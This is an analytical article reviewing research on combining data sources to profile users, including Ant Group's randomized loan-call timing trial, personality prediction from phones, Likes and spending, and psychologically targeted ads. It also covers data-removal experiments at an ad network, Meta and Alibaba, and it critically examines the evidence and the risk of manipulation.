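Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ablation. Removing the account tables changed the AUC by less than half a point on each of six tasks, and slightly improved it on two of them. Removing the behavior sequences lowered it by between 0.9 and 9.7 points, with the largest loss on film preferences. For purchasing power, the tables add little because either kind of data alone predicts almost as well as both together. The AUC was 0.953 with the sequences alone, 0.946 with the tables alone and 0.956 with both. Gao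 and colleagues call the two kinds of data complementary, but on this task they are close substitutes.

FOUND depended more on each data source when it had no labeled examples and had to match customers to a marketer's sentence. Without search text, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.2% on app clicks and from 67.6% to 60.2% on phone rental. This is probably because a classifier with thousands of labels can find other signals to replace the missing ones, while a system with only a sentence cannot. If so, combining data sources helps most with a new product or campaign, before the company has seen how anyone responds.

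When Dou and colleagues removed the account tables, accuracy at finding customers willing to use credit rose from 84.3% to 93.5%. Precision, the share of selected customers who belonged in the group, rose from 77.3% to 90.1%. This is surprising because the tables include records of spending and financial irregularities, which should help identify these customers. The researchers conclude that every data source helps and do not discuss this exception. The reported figures may be wrong, or the tables may have made it harder to match customers to the sentence describing this group.

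Adding more data of the same kind soon stops helping. *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) varied the amount of Alipay payment data used in training. Gains flattened beyond about 60 days of history and 30 million users, since people keep paying for the same things. Increasing the model from 0.2 to 0.4 billion parameters improved its training score but hardly changed its accuracy on real tasks. Compressing the repetitive histories into short codes helped more. The experiments tested the volume of data but not its variety, so they don't show whether adding a new source would help more than adding another month of payment records.

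### When extra data makes predictions worse

Ant Group's odd credit result has parallels in cross-domain recommendation, which uses what people do in one area, such as watching videos, to recommend things in another, such as music. The method is most useful for new users, whose tastes a music service doesn't yet know. But data from one area can also make recommendations in another worse, which researchers call negative transfer. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Cross-Domain Recommendation*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain that people show only part of their preferences in each area, so combining data from several areas can lead to poor recommendations.

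Suppose an office assistant orders lunch for twelve colleagues every day. A food app's records would show a heavy spender with varied tastes. If a shoe shop's model uses those records, it may recommend expensive shoes to someone who always buys cheap ones. The shop would have done better with its own sales data. A large data source can also crowd out a small one, because a model that has to compress everything into a short list of numbers will mostly fit whichever data is most plentiful.

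In a test by the phone maker OPPO, the way data sources were combined affected how well a model predicted users' behavior. OPPO can see what people search for and click on in its own app store and game center, but for other companies' games it sees only when people install, open or delete them. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *User Representation via Cross Multi-source Behavior Pre-training for Mobile Games*, predicted which phone users would start playing an older game, *Mini World*. Store and game-center records alone gave an AUC of 0.828, and install, open and delete records alone gave 0.849. Merging everything into one timeline gave 0.837, lower than the install, open and delete records alone. A model that kept the sources separate and then related them to one another reached 0.854.

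In one case from OPPO's data, a user looked up the game *Zombie Frontier* in the app store and the browser, perhaps after seeing an ad on TikTok, but never installed it. The store's records alone would suggest interest in the game, but combined with the installation records, they suggest that the interest was weak.

Joining datasets also requires enough people to appear in both. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) reports smaller gains on Amazon data than on data from Douban, a Chinese review site, or from an industrial platform. It suggests this is because too few users appeared in both of the Amazon product categories it tested. A super app hardly has this problem, because it records each user's activity under one account.

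Negative transfer gives people little lasting protection from profiling, because a company that tests its models will notice when a data source makes predictions worse, then drop it or find a better way to use it, as OPPO did. But because added sources can make predictions worse, the number of sources in a profile is a poor guide to how well the profile predicts.

### The loan calls

Alipay offers a credit product called a cash reserve and promotes it with automated voice calls. For two weeks, Ant Group randomly assigned customers to one of two ways of timing the calls. For one group, the system used Query-as-Anchor embeddings to choose a time when each customer was likely to be available and responsive. It called the other group at fixed times or according to simple rules.

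Yuan and colleagues report these increases in the group with the new timing:

- visits to the product's page: 4.2%
- visits to the page for drawing money: 17.7%
- the drawdown rate, meaning the rate at which customers took out money: 12.5%
- the average outstanding balance per user: 5.3%

These increases appear to be relative. If so, and if 80 in every 1,000 customers would have borrowed under the old timing, about 90 would borrow under the new one. The paper doesn't give the actual rate, so the 80 is invented. It also leaves out the number of customers and the margins of error, so readers can't tell how precise the results are.

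The trial is still good evidence of steering because Ant Group assigned the timing at random. The new timing led some people to borrow who would not otherwise have borrowed during those two weeks.

The forecasts behind the calls were only moderately accurate. In a test before the trial, the tuned model predicted who would respond to such calls with an AUC of 0.686, compared with 0.636 for Ant Group's existing specialized model. It predicted takeout interest and Ant Forest use much more accurately. Acting on the call forecasts still changed borrowing noticeably, so a system can steer many people without a high AUC.

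Drawdowns rose about three times as much, in percentage terms, as visits to the product page. This suggests that the new timing did more than catch people when they could answer the phone, which should have raised both by similar proportions. If both rates count the same customers, each visit became about 8% more likely to end in a loan. The calls may have come when people needed money or when they were less inclined to think it over, and the figures fit both explanations.

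Some of the extra borrowing may have been loans that customers would have taken later anyway. A well-timed call might have led a customer to draw money in the first week instead of the third, and that would appear as an increase in a two-week trial. The balance rose less than the drawdown rate, possibly because the additional loans were small, customers repaid them quickly, or older debts made up most of the balance.

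The trial doesn't isolate the effect of combining data sources. The two groups differed in whether the system learned each customer's timing, which model it used and which records that model drew on. A third group, with calls timed by the same method but using only bills, would have shown what the other five sources contributed. Some sources added little in Ant Group's ablations, so most of the benefit probably came from learning each customer's timing, though this is a guess because those ablations covered other tasks.

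In October, *Rethinking User Encoders* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later Ant Group paper, introduced a model that uses the same six sources but can relate earlier and later records in both directions. Its average AUC on ten tasks was 0.863, compared with 0.859 for a tuned Query-as-Anchor. Its two 14-day live trials made a cleaner comparison, because both groups had the same decision rules and only the embeddings differed. The AUC for predicting who would pay after seeing a marketing campaign rose from 0.944 to 0.956, and in fraud detection the rate of losses fell by 0.71%. These trials isolate the effect of the better model, but still not the effect of joining data from different sources. For the marketing campaign, the paper reports better forecasts but not whether more people paid.

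### Harm and manipulation

Yuan and colleagues measured success by how much people borrowed, which is what the lender wants, but the drawdown rate rises whether or not a loan helps the borrower. They do not report whether the additional borrowers repaid on time, what the loans cost them, whether they regretted borrowing or what they would have done otherwise.

Because Ant Group assigned the timing at random, it could follow both groups for several months and compare missed payments without running another experiment. It already has a risk model that predicts which borrowers will fall behind. In a separate two-week trial, the same embeddings produced a 1.96% improvement in a standard measure of how well that model separates those borrowers from the rest. The paper does not connect the two trials, so readers cannot tell whether the customers most responsive to a well-timed call were also the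 most likely to struggle with the debt.

The trial did not collect the facts needed to judge whether the calls were manipulative. It recorded only what customers did, not whether the calls reached them at a convenient time or when they were tired or anxious. The paper also does not mention telling customers why they were called at a particular time.

Asking borrowers a week later whether they would take the loan again would help tell the two apart. The paper's ethics statement covers encryption, access controls and audit logs, but not the effects of the calls on borrowers.

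## Personality read from phones and spending, and ads matched to it

Alipay's system timed its loan calls from records of past behavior, without anyone working out what kind of person each customer was. A better-known worry about profiling is that software will infer from a woman's records that she is anxious or outgoing, and an advertiser will then send her the version of an ad written for people with that trait. Researchers have studied both steps, but mostly in separate experiments with different people and data.

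Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Researchers score people on each trait with a questionnaire, then use software to try to predict those scores from the people's records.

### Thirty days of phone records

For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues put a logging app on the Android phones of 624 volunteers, who were mostly young and well educated. For 30 days the app recorded calls, texts, app use, music, location and battery charging, but not the content of messages. The researchers turned these logs into 1,821 measures in six classes: communication, app use, music, mobility, overall phone activity, and activity by day and by night.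 The volunteers also answered a 300-item questionnaire that scores five broad personality traits and 30 narrower ones, such as sociableness, a part of extraversion.

Stachl and colleagues trained models on data from some volunteers, tested them on others, and measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Among broad traits, the correlation was highest for extraversion (0.37), followed by conscientiousness (0.31) and openness (0.29). The highest for a narrow trait was 0.40, for sociableness. The models failed to predict emotional stability as a whole, though they could predict two of its parts, self-consciousness and carefreeness. They also failed on agreeableness (0.05) and all the narrower traits within it. The models did better than guessing the average score on 20 of the 35 traits.

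Some of the clues are easy to understand. Extraverts made more calls, especially at night, and conscientious people started using their phones earlier in the day. The models also predicted that people who tended to unplug their phones with the battery above 60% would have a greater love of order.

The researchers refitted their models on every combination of the six classes of data to estimate how much each class improved performance on average. For the broad traits, communication added 0.027 to their performance measure, nearly half of the total gain. App use added 0.014, day and night activity 0.013, overall phone activity 0.006 and music 0.001. Mobility lowered performance by 0.001, so a month of location data did not help predict these traits.

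The most useful classes of data differed between traits, which these averages don't show. Call records mattered most for extraversion, while the timing of phone use and the choice of apps mattered more for conscientiousness. Combining the classes therefore let the researchers predict more traits, which is different from predicting one trait much better. Stachl and colleagues write that adding purchase histories and social media would "almost certainly" improve accuracy, but they did not test this.

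### Facebook Likes and bank records

Seven years earlier, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) had reported similar results from a single kind of data, the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. The volunteers had a median of 68 Likes each. The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits. Even one Like provided some information, and each additional Like added less.

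Likes revealed other facts much more reliably than they revealed personality. The same method distinguished Democrats from Republicans with an AUC of 0.85 and men from women with an AUC of 0.93. Its predictions of age had a correlation of 0.75 with actual age.

Spending is a weaker guide to personality. Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019), in *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, studied 2,193 users of a British money-management app that gathered transactions from all their bank accounts and cards. A year of spending predicted the Big Five with an average correlation of only 0.15, and materialism with a correlation of 0.33. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that people choose Likes partly to show others who they are, whereas much of their spending goes on bills, groceries and their families.

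Part of the gap comes from the questionnaires. Gladstone and colleagues measured the Big Five with ten questions, and a short test gives noisy scores that no model can match closely. Correcting for this raises their average from 0.15 to 0.21, still well below the results for Likes.

Their study also tested, on a small scale, whether combining data improves predictions. Across all seven traits they measured, spending alone gave an average correlation of 0.19, age and gender alone gave 0.11, and the two together gave 0.20. Adding age and gender to the bank records thus raised the correlation by only 0.01, which suggests that the two sources largely overlap for this purpose. Whether spending and phone records would overlap as much is unknown. Gladstone and colleagues call for a study that collects several kinds of records from the same people.

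### What a correlation of 0.37 means for one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for, which is about 14% for a correlation of 0.37.

Another way to judge the figure is to split people at the median into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half, and ask how often the prediction puts someone in the correct one. If predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve, the answer for a correlation $r$ is

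$$P(\text{correct half}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

| Prediction | Correlation | Variation explained | In the correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness from Likes | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Extraversion from phone records | 0.37 | 14% | 62% |
| Materialism from spending | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Big Five from spending, average | 0.15 | 2% | 55% |

The phone model's prediction of extraversion is wrong for 38 people in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. An employer who used it to judge an individual applicant would be making a serious mistake.

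Advertisers can tolerate many more errors because they target groups. If an advertiser selected the 10% of people with the highest predicted extraversion, about three-quarters of them would really be in the more extraverted half of the population. The other quarter would get the wrong ad, which would cost the advertiser almost nothing.

### What language models have changed

The older methods need thousands of people who have handed over their records and answered a questionnaire. Language models can score personality without that data. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. Without special training, the models produced Big Five scores that agreed with people's descriptions of themselves.

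People may reveal more about themselves in a diary recorded for psychologists than in a request for a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. According to *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), earlier evaluations relied largely on synthetic text or on labels from crowd workers. It tests three models on interview transcripts instead. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected the most realistic data for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier predicted traits such as agreeableness and emotional stability with up to 60% accuracy, according to Desmarais (2026) in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.

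Whether 60% accuracy is good depends on how many groups the classifier sorted people into. With two equal groups, it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.31, no better than predictions from Likes in 2013. With three equal groups, it would be more impressive, because guessing would be right only a third of the time. The two traits that Desmarais mentions are also the ones that Stachl and colleagues could not predict from phone logs, which did not include message content. What people write may therefore reveal traits that their calls and app use do not.

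Cögendez and colleagues used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and today's best models might extract more from the same chats. *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025) used a language model to estimate students' loneliness from behavioral data collected on their smartphones, and found that giving it a single worked example made its estimates from typing and app use significantly more accurate. So far, language models have clearly made it easier to infer personality, but there is little evidence that they do it much more accurately from everyday records.

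### Matching Facebook ads to personality

The best-known test of matching ads to personality is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers target users by their Likes but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database of Likes and questionnaire scores for millions of users to pick Likes that were typical of people at either end of a trait. Liking *Stargate*, for example, was associated with introversion.

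The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Half the ads suited extraverts and half suited introverts, and each kind went to both audiences. The second did the same for a crossword app, with ads for people high or low in openness. Dividing purchases or installs by the number of people reached gives these rates per 100,000:

| Ad | Matching audience | Opposite audience |
|---|---|---|
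| Beauty, for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Beauty, for extraverts | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Crossword, for low openness | 956 | 537 |
| Crossword, for high openness | 478 | 415 |

The effects look large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. Women who saw a matching beauty ad were 54% more likely to buy, but this raised purchases only from 9.8 to 15.1 per 100,000 women, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached. Matching the beauty ads had no effect on clicks. People who saw a matching crossword ad were about 30% more likely to install the app, which meant one extra install for every 650 people.

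A retailer can profit from such small effects because ads are cheap. But the comparison overstates the benefit of matching, because it sets matched ads against ads written for the opposite audience, which no sensible advertiser would send. The realistic alternative is to show everyone the ad that works best overall.

For the crossword app, showing everyone the ad for people low in openness would have worked slightly better than matching. People high in openness installed the app more often after seeing that ad (537 installs per 100,000 people) than after seeing their own (478), though the difference may be due to chance. If the two audiences were of equal size, matching would bring 717 installs per 100,000 people, and showing everyone the low-openness ad would bring 746. By Mosaffa and Rafieian's measure, knowing people's openness had no value here, because it would not have changed which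 ad to show. For the beauty retailer, matching would bring 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people, 11% more than the 13.6 from showing everyone the introvert ad, but that gain depends on a difference among extraverts that could also be due to chance.

The third campaign, which was closer to ordinary marketing, was for a bubble-shooter game that a company already advertised to fans of similar games. The researchers found from those fans' Likes that they were unusually introverted. The researchers then compared the company's usual ad, which promised intense action, with one that began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. Installs were 15% higher with the new ad (374 per 100,000, compared with 324). The researchers used personality to write the ad, not to choose who saw it.

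Matz and colleagues call their results conservative because they judged each person's personality by a single Like. Someone with a person's full history could estimate personality more accurately, and matching ads to it might then work better. But the experiments did not test this, so they provide no evidence about what a cross-domain profile would add.

### The dispute over who saw the ads

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected that the campaigns were not randomized experiments. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members of that audience see each ad, favoring people who seem likely to respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

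A made-up example shows how this could create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose that half of an audience loves puzzles and installs the app 1.2% of the time, while the other half installs it 0.2% of the time, and that the ad's wording affects neither group. If the software shows the first ad mostly to puzzle lovers, so that they make up 70% of its viewers but only 30% of the second ad's, the install rates will be 0.9% and 0.5%. The first ad will then appear to be 80% more effective.

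*Reply to Eckles et al* accepts that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but argues that they are unlikely to explain these results. The beauty campaign offers some support for this. Each ad did better with its intended audience, so the algorithms would have had to find the keener shoppers for both matched pairs of ad and audience and miss them for both mismatched pairs. A preference for one ad over the other would not produce that pattern.

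Still, software that learns from responses could do something close to it. If a few introverts respond early to the introvert ad, the software may show it to more women like them, which would make a small real effect look larger. The crossword campaign also reached its audiences unevenly. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching ad and only 8,926 saw the other. A random split with equal budgets would not normally produce such a gap. Matz and colleagues' results held after they adjusted for age, and in the crossword campaign for gender as well, but Facebook's software can sort people by much more than age and gender.

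Later work has strengthened the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated this problem, called divergent delivery, in a real test of competing ads. It advises advertisers to keep using such tests if they only want to know which ad will do best on the same platform under the same settings. But anyone asking whether an ad's wording changed people's behavior needs to know whether the ad won because of its wording or because of who saw it. *The A-B Test Deception*, a talk on the same problem, treats assigning an ad to a user and showing it to them as separate decisions, because platforms randomize only the assignment. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, a 2026 study of educational ads, found signs that Meta's ad manager had not distributed the study's ads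 at random.

Another group of critics, Sharp and colleagues, argued that the campaigns refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) reject this in *Reply to Sharp et al*. The campaigns are best read as weak evidence that matching ads to personality can increase sales a little, but they can't show how much of the increase came from the matching.

### Ads written by AI

Writing a separate ad for every type of person used to be expensive. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can write such ads as well as people. In their first experiment, 400 Americans rated one-line ads for an imaginary phone, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3.5, now an old model. Each ad was aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. The researchers controlled who saw which ad, so Facebook's delivery software could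 not distort the results.

The AI's openness ad worked better on its intended audience. On a scale from 1 to 5, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14, compared with 3.69 for everyone else. The neuroticism ad did worse on its intended audience, with people high in neuroticism rating their intention at 3.77 and others at 4.15, though this difference may be due to chance. The human-written ads showed a similar pattern. When participants saw all four ads side by side, they chose the AI's 51% of the time, which is effectively a tie.

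Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation exploits a weakness in how someone decides. A tendency to worry fits that description much better than a taste for novelty does, but matching ads to that trait did not work. This was only one experiment with one-line phone ads, so appeals to anxiety may still work for insurance or loans.

In the second experiment, newer models wrote ads based on four general principles of persuasion instead of personality, and an image generator illustrated them. 800 people each compared one of these ads with a human-made ad based on the same principle, and they preferred the AI's ad 59% of the time. The preference was strongest for appeals to authority (63%) and popularity (62.5%). For appeals to scarcity, such as "only a few left", the AI's ad had no clear lead (51.5%).

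The experiments show that an advertiser without any data about its audience can now get ads that people prefer to professional work, which raises the standard that a personalized ad has to beat. Comparing the two experiments doesn't establish that general persuasion works better than personalization, because they used different models, images and measures, and Meguellati and colleagues warn against comparing the size of their effects. One of the researchers also picked the best AI ad from several versions, and people who like an ad may not buy the phone.

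### Whether a platform needs to know someone's personality

A platform that can observe how people respond does not need a personality score. The score is itself a calculation from the platform's records. If $X$ stands for the records and $T = g(X)$ for the trait estimate, then in the earlier notation

$$V_T \le V_X$$

because any rule that chooses an ad from the trait could also start from the records, calculate the trait and make the same choice. Reducing a year of purchases to five numbers can only throw information away. Some of what it discards, such as the fact that someone bought a phone last week, may matter far more to a phone advertiser than how outgoing they are.

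The inequality applies to a platform that has found the best rule for using its records, but in practice a platform may have too little data to find it. The beauty campaign produced only 390 purchases from three million women, and a new product has none. Personality can then serve as a shortcut, because researchers have already learned from other people what extraverts tend to like. It also gives a copywriter or a language model something to write about. A copywriter who is told that an audience is introverted can write about winding down after a hard day, but couldn't get an idea from a user embedding of 128 numbers. As responses accumulate, the platform can learn from them directly, and the shortcut loses most of its value.

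Trait scores are a poor warning sign of manipulation because a system can exploit a trait without estimating it. Gladstone and colleagues worry that firms could use spending records to find people with low self-control and send them gambling ads. A system trained only to get more bets could end up targeting the same people because they respond. Its engineers could check for this by giving a short self-control questionnaire to a random sample of the people the system selected and to a sample of those it passed over.

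## What advertising loses when a data source is removed

A platform that has a record of what someone clicks and buys has little use for their personality score, and it may not need the whole record either. Researchers can test how much of the record it needs by removing some of the data and measuring how much worse the platform's choices become. This comes closer to measuring steering than an AUC does, because it measures how the data affects what people click and buy. Three large studies have done this, using an Asian ad network, Meta and Alibaba.

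### Location and click history in an ad network

Mosaffa and Rafieian applied their test for complements and substitutes to an ad network that held over 85% of the mobile advertising market in a large Asian country. The network showed a banner at the bottom of phone apps and replaced it every minute. The data, from October 2015, cover ten common ads, 439,157 new users and 10.3 million impressions (individual showings of an ad).

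The researchers compared four rules for choosing an ad. Every rule used the context of the impression, such as the app, the time of day and the brand of phone. One used only this context, one added the user's location, one added behavior (mainly the ads the user had already seen and clicked), and one added both. Each rule picked the ad that a model estimated the user was most likely to click.

The network never ran these rules, so Mosaffa and Rafieian had to work out from old data what would have happened. They could do this because the network's auction includes a lottery. An ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid multiplied by a quality score, so if two ads compete and these products are 2 and 1, the first wins two-thirds of the time. The quality scores are the same for every user, so chance decides who sees which of the eligible ads. The lottery sometimes showed the ad that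 a new rule would have chosen.

Inverse propensity scoring uses only those matching impressions. It weights each one by one divided by the probability that the lottery would pick that ad, so that rare matches count for more. The estimated click rate under a rule $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}[A_i = \pi(X_i)]}{p(A_i \mid X_i)}\, Y_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of impressions, $A_i$ is the ad the network showed, $\pi(X_i)$ is the ad the rule would have shown, $p$ is the lottery's probability of showing $A_i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is 1 if the two ads match and 0 otherwise.

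In an invented example, the lottery shows each person a game ad with probability 1/3 or a soap ad with probability 2/3. A new rule would show the game to 900 people and the soap to another 900. The lottery showed the game to 300 of the first group, who clicked 9 times, and the soap to 600 of the second, who clicked 12 times. To correct for the lottery's odds, each game click counts three times and each soap click one and a half times, which gives 27 + 18 = 45 clicks from 1,800 people, or 2.5%. Simply dividing the 21 actual clicks by the 900 people who saw the ad the rule would have chosen gives 2.3%, which is too low because only a third of them saw the game, while the rule would show it to half.

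The method fails if the lottery could never have shown the ad the rule chose, or if an unobserved factor influenced both which ad appeared and whether the user clicked. The auction's design largely prevents both problems. However, Mosaffa and Rafieian estimated the probabilities from the data instead of calculating them from the bids, so errors in those estimates could affect the results.

The network's actual click rate was 1.76%. These are the estimated gains over that rate, along with each model's AUC for predicting clicks:

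| Data used | AUC | Gain in click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 0.720 | 20.4% |
| Context and location | 0.722 | 28.7% |
| Context and behavior | 0.809 | 30.3% |
| All three | 0.812 | 41.5% |

Nearly half of the total gain required no information about the person beyond the context. Location hardly improved the predictions as measured by AUC, yet it helped in choosing ads almost as much as behavior did, so AUC alone greatly understates its value. A likely reason is that past clicks mostly show who clicks on ads in general, which improves the forecast for every ad without changing which of the ten is best, whereas people in different places may prefer different ads.

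If location and behavioral data are complements, location should add more when behavioral data is also available. Adding location to behavior raises the gain in click rate from 30.3% to 41.5%, or 11.2 points, while adding it to context alone raises the gain from 20.4% to 28.7%, or 8.3 points. The 2.9-point difference suggests complements, but it amounts to only about 5 clicks per 10,000 impressions, with a margin of error from 1 fewer click to 12 more (p = 0.127). Mosaffa and Rafieian therefore conclude that the overall figures show neither complements nor substitutes. The difference may be even smaller, because the paper also gives the context-only click rate as 2.08%. That would be a gain of 18.2% instead of 20.4%, which would reduce the difference to less than a point.

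### How quickly location loses its value

The value of location data changes as a user sees more impressions, which the average does not show. For the first one or two impressions, the network has almost no behavioral data, so the rule that uses all the data does about as well as the one that uses location alone. Between about 5 and 25 impressions, the two sources are complements, meaning location helps more when combined with a short click history than on its own. Beyond about 25 impressions, they become substitutes, and location still helps a little, but less than it would without the click history. Since the network replaces its banner every minute, a user can reach 25 impressions in less than half an hour.

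Mosaffa and Rafieian also tested why location helps. Neighbors might influence one another, for instance by talking about a promotion, or they might have similar incomes and tastes. A longer click history would reveal a person's tastes but not what the neighbors were saying. After accounting for behavior, the researchers measured how similar click rates were in neighboring counties using Moran's I, a statistic that is close to zero when there is no geographic pattern. It was 0.069 for the earlier half of users' impressions and 0.025 for the later half, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They say this rules out influence between neighbors, but failing to detect a pattern is not enough to rule it out. The result does suggest that location mostly stood in for tastes that people's clicks later revealed.

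The timing is less certain. Every user contributes early impressions, but only heavy users reach the later ones, so some of the change may come from the different mix of users. This problem affects the county comparison less because it uses earlier and later impressions from the same people.

The finding supports a practical limit on tracking, since an ad network could use location data for new users and stop collecting it once it has their click history. But Mosaffa and Rafieian decline to extend their conclusions to ride-hailing, food delivery or local shops, which include some of the main businesses of a super app. A delivery service needs a location for every order, even from long-standing customers. The study also used behavioral data from a single ad network, so it does not show whether data on payments and meals could replace each other in the same way.

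### Purchase reports from other websites

Meta can see what people do on Facebook and Instagram, but most purchases happen elsewhere. Many shops therefore install a piece of Meta's code, known as a pixel, that reports purchases on their websites to Meta. Meta uses these reports to learn which users are likely to buy and shows them the shop's ads.

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured how much less effective ads would be if Meta could not aim them at likely buyers. Their experiment ran for a week in fall 2021 on 70,909 live campaigns. For each campaign, they took two random slices of the audience, each with 5% of the budget. Meta kept showing the ads to people it expected to buy in one slice, and showed them to people it expected to click in the other. Meta can learn who is likely to click from its own apps.

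In each slice, Meta also withheld the ads from a random tenth of users. When a campaign's ad won the auction for one of these people, Meta showed the runner-up instead. The experiment measures uplift, the number of customers the ad added, by comparing these people's purchases with those of people who received the ad. It also avoids the main flaw of the Facebook personality campaigns, because although Meta's software could favor certain users, it selected the people in both groups in the same way.

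The median campaign aimed at buyers brought in 26.2 additional customers per $1,000, at a cost of $38.16 each. Aiming at clickers instead lost a median of 6.2 customers per $1,000, which leaves 20.0 at $49.93 each. That is 24% fewer customers for the same money, or a 31% higher cost per customer, which is the paper's headline figure. An advertiser spending $1,259 a week, the median in the sample, would gain 25 customers instead of 33.

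The experiment did not remove all of the outside data, because doing so was impractical. Meta's model for predicting clicks could still use information from other websites. Wernerfelt and colleagues argue that losing all of this data would probably cost advertisers at least as much as the experiment measured. The experiment mainly removed the record of who had bought, which the model uses as the correct answers in training. So one company's data can improve another company's targeting by identifying who buys, even if it adds little to each person's profile. An ablation that only removes facts from people's profiles would miss this benefit.

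About 10% of campaigns would have gained more customers by aiming for clicks. The researchers suggest this is because a model trained on purchases can spend the budget on people who were going to buy anyway, like customer A in the discount example.

The effects also varied with the size of the advertiser, which the study judged by past spending on Meta:

| Advertisers | Added customers per $1,000 | Loss when aiming for clicks | Share lost |
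|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.2 | 6.2 | 24% |
| Smaller half | 80.9 | 17.6 | 22% |
| Larger half | 13.5 | 3.8 | 28% |

Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that small advertisers suffer more, because they lose more customers per $1,000 of ad spending. However, large advertisers lose a slightly larger percentage of their ads' effectiveness. The researchers prefer the absolute comparison because a ratio of two medians is hard to interpret, but the percentages weaken the argument that privacy rules mainly hurt small firms.

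Two of the four researchers, Wernerfelt and Moakler, worked for Meta at the time, and Moakler owns Meta stock. Meta could check the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings. The other two report no financial ties to the company. Meta benefits if people believe that tracking is valuable, but random assignment across so many campaigns makes the main result hard to distort. A bigger limitation is that the experiment estimates what one advertiser would lose if it alone stopped using the data. If every advertiser lost the data at once, ad prices and targeting methods would change too.

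### Alibaba's homepage without personal data

The Alibaba experiment removed far more data. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 555,800 customers into two groups on an ordinary day in summer 2019. For one group, the homepage algorithm could use each customer's demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. For the other, it could use only data about products and sellers, so it recommended popular products.

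The click rate on recommended products fell by 75% and the value of homepage sales by 81%, according to CKGSB (2024), the business school where Sun now teaches. The number of different products on display fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 filled 90% of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their homepage sales, while leading sellers lost 79%. USC Marshall's *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023) reports that purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns.

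These numbers cover only the homepage, so they make personal data look more necessary than it is. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also tracked the same customers' use of the search bar. Average homepage spending fell from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer (the paper does not name the currency), a loss of 1.106. Spending through search rose by 0.584, offsetting 52.8% of that loss.

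The paper also reports that search purchases rose by 6.4%. If that figure refers to sales value, customers had been spending about 9.1 each through search, and their total spending through search and the homepage fell by only about 5%, from about 10.5 to 10.0, despite the 81% drop on the homepage.

Many customers therefore bought through search what they would otherwise have bought from the homepage, so the recommendations had mostly saved them effort. The remaining loss could include purchases that the homepage would have prompted and purchases that people only postponed. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) point out in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* that the experiment, at seven hours, was too short to separate the two.

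Yuan, Chen and colleagues also found evidence that recommendations can create demand. When the homepage used no personal data, it showed 300% more grocery and furniture products, and customers then searched for 20% more products in those categories. Seeing the products apparently led customers to look for more of them, so the homepage steered them even without their personal data.

Because the experiment removed all personal data at once, it provides no evidence of how much a second source would add to the first. Alibaba might have kept most of its homepage sales with shopping history alone.

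### Better matches and exploited weaknesses

Clicks and purchases cannot show whether using the data helped the customer. As with the late-night loan offer, a sale looks the same in the records whether the ad reached the buyer at a convenient time or in a weak moment.

The advertising industry usually argues that restricting targeted ads would harm consumers as well as businesses, according to Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*. Testing the claim about consumers requires evidence of what happens after they buy something, or of what they could have bought instead.

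Wernerfelt and colleagues measured purchases again for one week, six months later. The median cost per customer still buying because of the original ads was $112.69 with purchase targeting and would have been $154.77 with click targeting. Repeat purchases may reflect satisfaction, but the researchers note that later ads or addiction could also explain them, and a gambling company's most vulnerable customers would look loyal by this measure.

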